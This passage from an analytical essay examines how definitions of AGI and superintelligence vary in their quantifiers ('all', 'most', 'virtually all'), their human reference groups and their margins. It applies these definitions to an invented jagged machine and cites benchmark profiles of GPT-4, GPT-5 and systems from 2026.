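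Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping extreme results, for example at 3 standard deviations, so that one vastly superhuman ability doesn't outweigh the rest. The memory example is already within that cap. Burnell and colleagues mention a more sophisticated alternative called item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from performance on individual test questions. This could give a more reliable score, but a single score for memory still can't show which part failed. Testers would have to report the parts separately or set a minimum for each, and setting minimums would bring back a strict "all" for a much longer list.

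*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a system may answer one question correctly and then give a confident but wrong answer to one that looks much the same. It can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because users can't tell in advance where it will fail.

Five of the ten faculties still need better tests. In March 2026, DeepMind launched a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which Burnell and Kelly's announcement describes as having the largest gaps in testing. Without good tests for these five, nobody can show that a system is above the median on all ten faculties, or even on most of them, since the other five are exactly half.

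### The best person in the sample

The 2026 framework has no equivalent of the 2023 level "outperforms 100% of humans". In a footnote, Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to equal or beat the highest human score on every faculty, but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Their text puts the strongest of the three profiles at the 99th percentile, but the caption to its illustration describes a system that beats the sample maximum.

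In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten score above the 99th percentile, so replacing one of them changes the estimate of that percentile only slightly. The maximum depends on a single person, and a second sample might contain someone far better or nobody as good. A larger sample also tends to have a higher maximum, so testers could make the requirement easier to meet by recruiting fewer people.

Outscoring everyone in a sample would not show that a machine beats everyone alive. A random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including anyone from the top one in a million. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on everything.

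### Generality in degrees

The 2023 framework has five levels of performance but only two categories of generality, "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but object that generality comes "in degrees rather than as a binary property". They argue that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general the agent is. They propose five levels of generality, plus a zero level for systems that can't do anything in any domain.

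| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | one specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | a closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in all domains | none |

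The objection is a fair criticism of the table but less fair to the text, where Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks and say that the share required is an open question. The new scale is clearly better at distinguishing a Go program, a self-driving car and a chatbot from one another. The 2023 table would call both the Go program and the car narrow, although driving involves a far wider set of tasks than Go.

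The scale is less useful near the thresholds that people dispute. Level G.4 runs from just over half of all domains to just short of all of them, so it includes both machines that barely satisfy "most" and machines that satisfy "virtually all". Level G.5 requires every task, so it has the same weakness as Good's "all". At the lower levels, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a rating, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say Claude reasons better and can operate a computer.

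Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set no percentile or reference group. An agent reaches G.4 if it can "successfully operate" in most domains, which might mean doing as well as a beginner or as well as a leading expert. Testers could fill this gap by reporting the share of domains covered at each percentile. For example, the machine described earlier reached the 50th percentile on 80 per cent of tasks, the 90th on 55 per cent and the 99th on 20 per cent. If each task stands for a separate domain, the machine is at G.4 when success means the 50th or 90th percentile, but only at G.3 when it means the 99th.

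## Which humans must be beaten, and by how much

A definition of superintelligence or AGI has to specify which humans a machine must beat, as well as on how many tasks. Good chose "any man however clever". In 1998 Bostrom compared a superintelligence with "the best human brains", but his 2014 book uses only "humans", as does OpenAI's Charter. The Future of Life Institute wrote "all humans" in its 2025 Statement.

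*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, points out that people vary enormously in their ability to do any given kind of mental work, so there is no single "human level" for a machine to reach. It therefore matters which humans a definition picks.

Because Good wrote "however clever", a machine that loses to a human genius does not meet his definition. Taken literally, the phrase may also cover people who could exist but don't, so a machine would have to surpass cleverer people not yet born as well as everyone alive. Bostrom avoided this in a wording quoted by Wilks, which compares superintelligences with the best "current" human minds.

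### "Humans" without "all"

Linguists call a plural noun without "all", "some" or "the" a bare plural. General statements with bare plurals, known as generics, allow exceptions, but no fixed percentage determines how many. "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only adult females lay them. "Ducks are female" sounds false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true, although very few do.

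Comparisons work in a similar way. "Men are taller than women" is true of typical men and women, and nobody takes it to mean that every man is taller than every woman. The Charter's phrase "outperform humans" could therefore mean at least three things:

- The machine does better than a typical person.
- It does better than most people.
- It does better than the people who do that work for a living.

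The first two usually give the same answer, unless "typical" means average and a few experts pull the average far above what most people can do. The third can be much harder to satisfy. Most adults know no Finnish, so a machine that can translate a few Finnish phrases outperforms most of them, but it is far worse than a translator.

Listeners normally choose the reading that makes a comparison worth stating. Someone who hears that a program translates Finnish better than humans will think of translators. The Charter is about economically valuable work, so the most natural reading compares the machine with professionals, the people who do that work for a living. That reading doesn't settle whether the machine must beat a typical professional or nearly all of them. Morris and colleagues seem to have assumed nearly all, since they matched the Charter with their 99th-percentile level.

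Bostrom's 2014 definition doesn't specify a kind of work that would narrow down which "humans" it means. If the word means typical humans, an extraordinarily gifted person could in principle be a superintelligence by greatly exceeding the typical person in virtually all domains. His earlier phrase "the best human brains" rules this out, because no human can be much smarter than the smartest humans. He probably didn't intend the later wording to set a lower standard. The entry on superintelligence at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, avoids the problem by requiring performance that vastly exceeds that of "any human".

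In reports of particular events, a bare plural can mean "some". "Humans have walked on the Moon" is true because twelve people did. This reading doesn't suit a definition, which describes a lasting ability, but it often suits the evidence that a system meets the definition. A company may report that its system "beat humans" at a task when the system beat the few people the company tested.

### One hundred specialists

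"All humans" removes these doubts about which people count, but the 2025 Statement combines it with "essentially all cognitive tasks". The meaning then depends on scope, the order in which the two quantifiers apply:

- *Person by person:* for every human, the machine outperforms that human on essentially all tasks.
- *Task by task:* on essentially all tasks, the machine outperforms every human.

If 100 people are each the best at a different one of 100 tasks, a machine that is second best at every task loses to each person only on the task that person is best at.

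Suppose a machine beats each person on 99 of 100 tasks, which most people would accept as "essentially all", but every task has a champion who beats the machine. The sentence "it outperforms all humans on essentially all tasks" is true if the machine is compared with each person separately across all the tasks. It is false if a task counts only when the machine beats everyone at it, because the share of tasks that count is then 0.

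The task-by-task reading implies the person-by-person reading. A machine that beats everyone on the same 99 tasks must beat each person on at least those 99. The two readings are equivalent only if the machine must win at every task, because then it makes no difference whether we check people or tasks first. Good's definition therefore has no scope problem. The problem appears when a definition allows a few failures instead of requiring success at all tasks, because the machine can fail at different tasks against each person.

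Small exceptions add up when there are many opponents. If a machine loses to each of *n* people on at most a share *ε* of the tasks, the share of tasks on which it loses to at least one person is at most *nε*. In the example, *n* is 100 and *ε* is 0.01, so *nε* is 1, and the machine could lose to someone on every task. More than eight billion people are alive, so unless *ε* is below about one in eight billion, beating each person on most tasks guarantees almost nothing about beating everyone at once.

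The readings differ most when different people are best at different tasks. If one person were the best at 50 of the 100 tasks, the machine would beat her on only 50 and would not qualify under the person-by-person reading either. The best surgeon, the best chess player and the best translator of Finnish are almost certainly three different people, so the example is more realistic than it may look. Similarly, a decathlete may beat a champion sprinter at most events, and a champion shot-putter at most events, without being the best at any of them.

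Specialisation also makes the person-by-person reading easy to satisfy. Suppose there are 1,000 professions, each with one task, and everyone has trained for only one profession. A machine that is as good as a newly qualified member of every profession loses to an experienced surgeon at surgery but easily beats her at the other 999 tasks. It therefore far outperforms each experienced professional on 99.9 per cent of tasks, but few people would call it superintelligent when it is worse than all of them at their own jobs.

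### Which order the authors meant

The Statement puts "all humans" first, which slightly favours the person-by-person reading, but English allows both readings and the Statement doesn't specify one. Its list of concerns is better evidence, and it favours the task-by-task reading because it includes "human economic obsolescence". The newly qualified machine might be cheaper than an experienced surgeon, but it wouldn't be better at surgery, so employers would still have a reason to keep the surgeon. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "exceeds every human at almost every mental task" has the same ambiguity, and the task-by-task reading again fits their argument better.

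Other authors make the order clear. The 2016 entry that Yudkowsky and others edited takes one domain at a time and compares the machine with all humans in it. Morris and colleagues likewise describe superintelligence as doing tasks "at a level that no human can match".

Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts. It says that no human has this kind of intelligence, and that only a large collection of top experts would have it if their abilities were combined. Bostrom's "best human brains in practically every field" is less clear, because it could mean either the best brains in each field or the best all-round minds, who may be worse in every field than that field's leading specialist.

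A definition can also specify how often the machine must outperform humans, since results vary from one attempt to the next. In the 2016 entry, a machine is "weakly superhuman" in a domain if it is better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. A chess program that usually beats the world champion and never loses to an amateur might qualify.

The phrase "better than all the humans most of the time" is also ambiguous in scope. It can mean that the machine beats each human in most rounds of a contest, or that in most rounds it beats every human. Suppose a machine has a 99 per cent chance of beating each of 100 opponents in a round, and the results are independent. It meets the first standard but fails the second, because it beats all 100 in the same round only about 37 per cent of the time.

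### Teams, firms and humanity

For tasks that one person can do alone, the task-by-task reading amounts to a contest with an ideal team. If each of the 100 specialists does the task he or she is best at, the team beats the machine at all 100 tasks. Real teams can also do things that no member could do alone, such as building an airliner, so requiring a machine to beat teams sets a higher bar than requiring it to beat every individual.

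Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence, partly because they are not "intellects", yet it allowed a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers". He evidently thought that networked machines could form a single intellect but that people organised into companies do not.

According to the EA Forum, Bostrom's 2014 book defines a collective superintelligence as a system made up of many smaller intellects whose overall performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Current systems include companies and research communities, so AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for hypothetical systems much more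 powerful than any human group today.

A single machine therefore has to greatly exceed humans, while a group has to greatly exceed the best existing groups, so a machine and a company with identical abilities could get different labels. If superintelligence matters because of what it can do to the world, it is hard to see why a company should need more ability than a machine to qualify. One possible defence is that the term should pick out something new. Companies that can do more than any individual already exist, and a definition that included them would not help anyone think about what might come next.

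The distinction between one machine and many is also hard to maintain. A thousand copies of a program no better than an average clerk could process a large batch of forms faster than even the cleverest person. If the copies count as one machine, that machine outperforms every individual human at the task solely because there are so many copies. Comparing it with groups of people removes this advantage, because a thousand clerks could keep up.

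*From AGI to ASI* sets a high bar, comparing the system with large collectives of human experts, partly because one artificial superintelligence might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel. It defines a collective's performance as the best that well-coordinated people, recruited from the whole human population, could achieve, either as a group of the ideal size or through their best individual. Including individuals accounts for tasks that groups do badly, such as holding a conversation.

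The paper describes a suitable opponent as tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural resources of 2010. That is at least 100,000 person-years of work. The superintelligence must reliably do better and take less time, perhaps a tenth as long or less.

The date keeps the human standard from rising without limit as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. According to the paper, experts with 2010 technology couldn't do that in ten years. In his 2014 book, Bostrom also fixes a date for collective superintelligence, the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present-day humanity might seem close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

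Nobody can run the contest that *From AGI to ASI* describes. The closest a tester could come is to compare a machine with what a large corporation or a whole research field achieved over a decade, but fields rarely put everyone to work on one problem. The paper doesn't need a test, because it uses its definition to discuss how AI might develop after AGI.

The paper also considers defining superintelligence by "human obsolescence", the point at which the machine performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. The paper rejects this definition because it could set the bar much higher if people using AI could still add something to a very powerful system. It could also mislead readers into thinking that people would be unnecessary, when they would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

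| What the machine is compared with | Term | Who sets the bar there |
|---|---|---|
| One median person | AGI | *From AGI to ASI* |
| One well-educated adult | AGI | *A Definition of AGI* |
| Every individual | ultraintelligent machine, superintelligence | Good, Future of Life Institute |
| The top experts at each task | "full" AGI | Keep the Future Human |
| Large groups of experts | superintelligence | *From AGI to ASI* |
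| Collective human expertise | superintelligence | Keep the Future Human |
| Any current cognitive system, including organisations | collective superintelligence | Bostrom's 2014 book |

Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human*, a machine that matches but does not surpass the top expert at every task would be a full AGI. *From AGI to ASI* says such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but places it between its own definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

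### Far, greatly, significantly

Definitions that use words such as "far surpass" and "greatly exceeds" require a large margin but don't specify a unit for measuring it, and the choice of unit can determine whether a machine qualifies. If the best human proofreader catches 99 per cent of errors and a machine catches 99.9 per cent, the machine is ahead by less than one percentage point but misses only a tenth as many errors. That difference might matter far more to a publisher of drug-dosage tables than to a newspaper.

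A machine can also be faster than people without producing better work. *Keep the Future Human* allows a superintelligence to outperform people in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures", so a machine that wrote legal briefs a thousand times faster than the best lawyers, but no better, might count. *From AGI to ASI* requires better results as well as greater speed.

The Statement's word "significantly" has two meanings. In ordinary English, a significant difference is large or important. In statistics, it is a difference that would be unlikely to appear by chance if there were no real difference, and it can be tiny. Suppose the best person answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and a machine answers 71 per cent. If each answers a separate set of about 17,000 questions, the one-point difference is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the machine instead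 gets nine out of ten questions right and the person gets seven out of ten, the difference is large but not statistically significant.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which ranks AI systems in levels, uses the statistical meaning. At its superintelligence level, a system must surpass "expert ensembles" in every tested family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, and must meet other conditions such as sustained self-improvement. For each family, the tester takes the machine's average lead over the experts and divides it by the standard error, a measure of how uncertain that average is:

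*m* = average lead ÷ (*s* / √*k*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the lead across tasks, and *k* is the number of tasks in the family. The machine passes if *m* reaches a chosen value, such as 2.

The value of *m* depends on the number of tasks in the test as well as the machine's ability. If the average lead is 1 point and *s* is 5 points, *m* is 1 for a family of 25 tasks, 2 for 100 tasks and 20 for 10,000 tasks. The machine fails the first test and passes the other two with the same one-point lead. A significance test is a sensible way to check that a lead is real, but it can't show that the lead is large.

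The Statement almost certainly means a large margin. It addresses the public and warns of dangers as grave as extinction, and a barely detectable lead would add very little to "outperform". Stating the requirement precisely would still mean choosing a size for the lead and testing whether the machine has it.

### Twice the human gap

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from a group that studies AI timelines, uses differences between people as its unit. It defines three levels:

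- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further above the best human researcher at the leading AI project than that researcher is above the project's median researcher. The first gap must be "2x greater" than the second.
- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* outdoes the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its lead over them is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional.

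"2x greater" could mean twice or three times as large, but a formula in the notes shows that it means twice. If the best human is one unit above the median, a superintelligence must be two units above the best human, or three above the median.

The required speed or score depends heavily on whether the gap between the best and the median professional is measured as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose the median professional types 60 words a minute and the best types 200. The difference is 140, so a machine that beats the best by twice that difference types 480 words a minute. The ratio is 3.33, so a machine that beats the best by that ratio twice over types about 2,200 words a minute.

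The AI Futures Project avoids choosing between such scales by using ranks, which are the same on both. It converts the percentage of people the machine outperforms into the number of standard deviations above the median that matches that percentage on a normal curve. If the best typist outperforms 99.9% of people, she is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A superintelligence has to be three times as far above it, at about 9.3.

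On a normal curve, only about one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so in all likelihood no such person has ever existed. The AI Futures Project solves this by imagining an unlimited number of people drawn from the process that produced the real ones, for example by sampling from "parallel Earths".

To measure the gap for typing, a tester would therefore have to estimate how fast a one-in-10²⁰ typist would type. Data on real typists can show how speed rises from the median to the best, but extrapolating so far beyond the best is guesswork. It is harder than estimating the highest score in a real population, because that score exists. Human bodies might limit typing speed to 300 words a minute on any number of Earths, in which case a machine would pass easily. If there were no such limit, the required speed could be much higher.

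The required margin also depends on the size of the profession. The best of a million typists is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, so the machine has to be about 9.5 standard deviations above her. If she is the best of a thousand, it has to be only about 6.2 above her. A machine could therefore face a harder test in a common occupation than in a rare one, just because more people work in it.

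To reduce this problem, the AI Futures Project redefines "the median professional" as the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, an American university admissions test, had trained professionally for the task. This applies the same population to every task, but it replaces a group that testers could find with a hypothetical one. Most people who took the SAT have never trained as radiologists, and those who have are unusual, so testers can't assume their results represent how everyone else would perform.

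The model's working definitions also put a number on the quantifier. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, a superintelligence must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote-work jobs in the United States, at the level the doubled gap requires. A top-human-expert-dominating AI must meet the same 95 per cent standard, but without the doubled gap. This working definition looks weaker than the verbal one, because automating a job may require only the skill of an ordinary employee rather than a top expert.

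These definitions suit a forecasting model, which needs some numerical threshold and can assume a normal curve. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough". The definitions would be harder to apply to a real machine, especially for jobs that people can do perfectly. If one trained person in a thousand makes no errors at some job, a flawless machine can't do better than that person, so it can never be 9.3 standard deviations above the median. If more than 5 per cent of remote jobs are like this, no machine can meet the definition.

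## The same machine judged by each definition

The choice between "all", "virtually all" and "most" matters only when a machine is well above people at some kinds of work and below them at others. A machine at the same percentile of human ability in every kind of work would meet a definition's threshold in all of them or in none, so it would be classified the same way under all three wordings.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this "jagged intelligence" in 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he contrasted it with the human brain, where many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. An employer can therefore infer a good deal about a person's other abilities from a few test results, but much less about a machine's.

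### An invented machine

The machine, the shares of tasks and the shares of wages in this table are invented. Each percentile compares the machine with people who do that kind of work. To keep the arithmetic simple, the machine performs at the same level on all tasks of the same kind.

| Kind of cognitive work | Share of tasks | Share of wages | Machine's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10% | 20% | beats everyone |
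| Mathematics | 5% | 5% | beats everyone |
| Writing | 15% | 10% | 95th percentile |
| Research | 10% | 20% | 92nd percentile |
| Casework, such as insurance claims | 20% | 20% | 70th percentile |
| Teaching | 10% | 8% | 60th percentile |
| Management | 15% | 12% | 40th percentile |
| Visual work, such as inspecting photographs | 10% | 3% | 30th percentile |
| Learning a new job over months | 5% | 2% | 10th percentile |

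The machine is above the median in the first six rows, above the 90th percentile in the first four and ahead of everyone in the first two. Adding up those rows gives its covered share under each definition:

| Definition | Quantifier | Compared with | Share by tasks | Share by wages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | all | everyone | 15% | 25% | no |
| Bostrom's superintelligence (2014) | virtually all | "humans", read as everyone | 15% | 25% | no |
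| Superintelligence in the 2025 Statement | essentially all | everyone | 15% | 25% | no |
| Superintelligence in DeepMind's levels | most | everyone | 15% | 25% | no |
| Expert AGI in DeepMind's levels | most | 90th percentile | 40% | 55% | no by tasks, yes by wages |
| Competent AGI in DeepMind's levels | most | median | 70% | 83% | yes, unless it must also learn new skills |
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | most | "humans", read as a typical professional | 70% | 83% | yes, for cognitive work alone |

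The machine falls far short of all four definitions of superintelligence. Requiring a margin, such as "far surpass", could only lower its figure of 15 or 25 per cent. Even if Bostrom's "humans" means typical professionals, 83 per cent is too low for most readings of "virtually all".

Expert AGI is the only row where the result depends solely on how tasks are weighted. Software and research make up 20 per cent of tasks but 40 per cent of wages, and the machine is excellent at both. The share of work it does at the 90th percentile is therefore below half when tasks are counted equally and above half when they are weighted by wages. If "most" means more than half, the machine is an Expert AGI only under the wage weighting.

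A stricter reading of "most" produces the same split at the median. If the threshold is 75 per cent, the machine falls short of Competent AGI when measured by tasks (70 per cent) but passes when measured by wages (83 per cent). It would also fall short under the main table of DeepMind's 2023 paper, which requires "learning new skills", because it does worse at this than nine people in ten.

Whether the machine meets the Charter's definition depends largely on which "humans" it is compared with. It outperforms the median professional on 83 per cent of cognitive work by wages and the 90th-percentile professional on 55 per cent, both of which count as "most". Against the 99th percentile, the level that DeepMind's researchers matched with the Charter, its share is 25 per cent.

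The Charter's wording also includes physical work. Suppose cognitive work earns 60 per cent of all wages and the machine does no physical work. Its share of all paid work at the median is then 0.83 × 60 = 49.8 per cent, just short of "most". If cognitive work earned 61 per cent of wages, the share would be 50.6 per cent and the machine would pass. No one can divide the economy into cognitive and physical work that precisely, since many jobs involve both.

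Gubrud's 1997 definition is harder to apply because it requires only that a machine be "usable" in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. This machine manages better than 40 per cent of managers, and companies evidently find many of those managers usable. Even at learning a new job, it does better than one person in ten, and some of those people keep their jobs. If "usable" is read this leniently, the machine could come close to satisfying "essentially any", at least for the mental part of the work, even though it fails a stricter comparison that requires only "most".

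The table lists kinds of work, so definitions based on mental abilities need different data. Still, a machine this poor at learning a new job would probably score below the median in learning, one of the faculties Burnell and colleagues propose to test. If so, it would not match the generality of human intelligence under their framework.

### One gap left

Suppose the machine improves until it beats everyone at everything except visual work. It then beats everyone at 90 per cent of the work measured by tasks, or 97 per cent measured by wages. It still fails a definition that requires "all". If "virtually all" means at least 95 per cent, the machine fails that definition by tasks but passes it by wages.

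A different machine beats everyone at everything except learning a new job over months. Its covered share is 95 per cent by tasks and 98 per cent by wages, so it passes the 95 per cent reading of "virtually all" on both measures but also fails "all". By these measures, it is closer to superintelligence than the machine that can't do visual work.

But the machine's inability to retain what it learns over several months looks more serious. Companies expect new employees in any job to learn their products, customers and habits during the first few months. The table treats this as a separate kind of work worth 5 per cent of tasks, although people also need the same ability to do research or manage a department. A machine without it would have trouble beating everyone at projects that last several months, so the 95 per cent share may be impossible.

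The machine might get round the problem by keeping notes. *A Definition of AGI* describes a similar workaround in current systems, which use very long inputs to make up for a lack of long-term memory. According to the paper, this is inefficient and computationally demanding, and it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If better notes solved this, the machine could do long projects, and its poor score at learning a new job would matter much less.

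The gap could also grow as work changes. If a tenth of all tasks gave way to new ones that the machine couldn't learn, the share of tasks it covers would fall from 95 to about 86 per cent. Its developer could train a new version, perhaps with design help from the machine, which beats everyone at software and research. That version might close the gap, but the current machine would still have it.

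The machine that fails at visual work learns new jobs better than anyone, so it might be able to learn visual work too if it merely lacks practice, but practice won't help if it can't see fine detail. Whether a gap is inessential therefore depends on its cause and on what other work relies on the missing ability. Of the three ways to read the exceptions in "virtually all", only the one based on importance takes these into account.

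### How many tests each quantifier needs

So far the machine's abilities have been known exactly. In practice testers would have to estimate its covered share from a sample of tasks. Suppose they draw 100 tasks at random, with every task equally likely, and the machine matches the median professional on 70 of them. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the covered share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

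where *p* is the proportion of passes and *n* the number of tasks. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. The whole interval is above one half, so 100 tasks are enough to support "most". They wouldn't settle the matter if "most" meant 75 per cent, which lies inside the interval.

To estimate the share by wages, the testers should sample each task with probability proportional to the wages paid for it. Sampling all tasks with equal probability would include too little software and research work and too much visual work.

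"Virtually all" takes more testing, because the testers have to rule out a small failure rate. A machine that fails on 1 per cent of tasks still passes 300 random tasks in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 straight passes show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only that the machine fails on at most about 1 per cent of tasks.

| Claim | Random tasks needed, if the machine passes them all |
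|---|---|
| Covered share above 95% | 59 |
| Covered share above 99% | 299 |
| Covered share above 99.9% | 2,995 |
| Covered share of exactly 100% | every task on the list |

Testing a machine on a sample of tasks cannot prove that it can do "all" of them. If a list has 100,000 tasks and the machine fails at one, it has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing a random sample of 300.

How hard a definition is to test depends on the machine's distance from the threshold as well as on the quantifier. For the machine whose share of all paid work is 49.8 per cent, testers would need about 240,000 tasks before the interval excluded one half. This makes "most" practically impossible to test for that machine, though it would be easy to test for one at 70 per cent.

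These calculations also assume a random sample from a complete list of tasks, which no benchmark provides. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that mental abilities missing from AI training data also tend to be missing from the benchmarks AI companies use, so the resulting failures often go unnoticed. If so, 300 passes on such a benchmark guarantee nothing about the tasks the machine is most likely to fail.

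A machine can also pass a task by luck. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system may give very different results on repeated attempts at the same complex task. Testers would therefore have to repeat each task and decide how often the machine must succeed. To test for superintelligence, they would also have to compare the machine with the best person at each of the 300 sampled tasks, and finding those people would be much harder than writing the tasks.

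### Scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues provide one of the few measured profiles covering a wide range of mental abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Their ten domains of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical analysis of ability tests.

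The definition divides each domain into narrower abilities and describes tasks for each, many adapted from tests for people. One memory task is to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. The AGI score is the sum of the marks, and a system counts as AGI at 100 per cent.

| Domain, each worth 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
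| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's 57 per cent includes part marks, so it isn't a covered share and can't be read as "most". For instance, GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for quickly producing ideas and words from memory, so it fell short of the required standard there. The narrower abilities on which it got full marks are worth only 42 per cent. Counting by domain, it got full marks in two of the ten (reading and writing, and mathematics), for a covered share of 20 per cent. Only the figure that includes part marks is above one half.

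The threshold of 100 per cent makes this a definition with "all", so a total failure in one domain is enough to rule a system out, even if it does everything else perfectly and scores 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of "amnesia" that its high score could hide. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score.

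In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd contrasts Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities with DeepMind's phrase "a wide range" of tasks, which he considers vague. The list makes it clearer what a system has failed at. Scoring leaves more room for judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may reach different scores.

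A score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, so many well-educated adults would presumably score lower. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell how many adults would qualify as generally intelligent under the definition.

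The published scores don't cover models later than GPT-5. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year because of remaining problems such as false recall and an inability to keep learning.

### Uneven ability in 2026

Newer systems are similarly uneven. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that leading systems could write code and answer expert questions in mathematics and science, but struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks.

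AI performance relative to human experts can vary widely even within science. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, which summarises Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reports that the best score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, reached 93 per cent in 2025, against 81.2 per cent for human experts. On PaperArena, which is closer to research than to an exam, the best system scored 38.8 per cent and PhD-level experts scored 83.5 per cent. The top model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people.

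Counting the machine wins among such results can mislead, because the results may differ in date and in the human standard used. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares machines with people on several benchmarks. It includes 2023 results for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, and notes that AI agents have since improved. For office and household tasks, it assumes a human score of 100 per cent because people routinely do such tasks. The count would also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and nobody has shown that the benchmarks represent cognitive work in general.

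Testing people and machines on the same questions avoids part of this problem. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models from 2025 or earlier on abilities such as planning, judging their own knowledge and understanding other people's beliefs. It also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, divided equally among engineers, PhD students and high-school students.

On 9 of the 13 abilities compared (69 per cent), the best model score was higher than the average of every human group. Li and colleagues took the best score on each ability from any of the 18 models, so the nine scores may have come from different models. The result therefore does not show that any single model beat people on "most" abilities. The median model score was above the human averages on only one ability.

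No model could outscore people on two of the other four abilities, because people had reached 100 per cent on both in a pilot test. Leaving those two out raises the best models' result to 9 out of 11, or 82 per cent. On overall score, however, the best model and the engineers were almost level, at 66.8 and 66.7.

An average can also be the wrong way to combine abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, give the example of a person with excellent spatial reasoning who has never learned the actions involved in driving. That person can't drive, however high the average of the two abilities is. In other tasks a strength can make up for a weakness, as when careful planning compensates for a poor memory for appointments.

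Prunty and colleagues' method lets testers choose how far one ability can offset another. If a job needs two abilities equally and a system's levels are 8 and 2, the system scores 5 by the ordinary average, 4 by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) and 2 by its weakest ability. They use the geometric mean by default. To find out which abilities matter for which work, they asked 410 employees to divide 100 points among the five abilities most essential to each of their main activities.

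They also built profiles of six AI systems from a set of nearly 20,000 test questions. The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families. This suggests that different companies' models tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a company can't count on filling one model's gaps by buying another.

Users may run into gaps in an AI system's abilities more often than a simple count of the gaps suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares an AI system to a bridge whose supports are tasks it has mastered. If the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres, they average 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the distance over the long gaps, so the gap beneath them averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. Doubling the number of supports would halve every gap, but the person would still spend 80 per cent of the distance over the longer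 ones.

In the model, a user's tasks fall evenly across the bridge. But someone who knows where a system is unreliable can avoid those tasks, so the average over all tasks may be too pessimistic for that user. The comparison mainly shows why weights matter in a definition of AGI. Long and short gaps are equally common, but they don't account for equal shares of what people ask a system to do.

### Gaps inside a task

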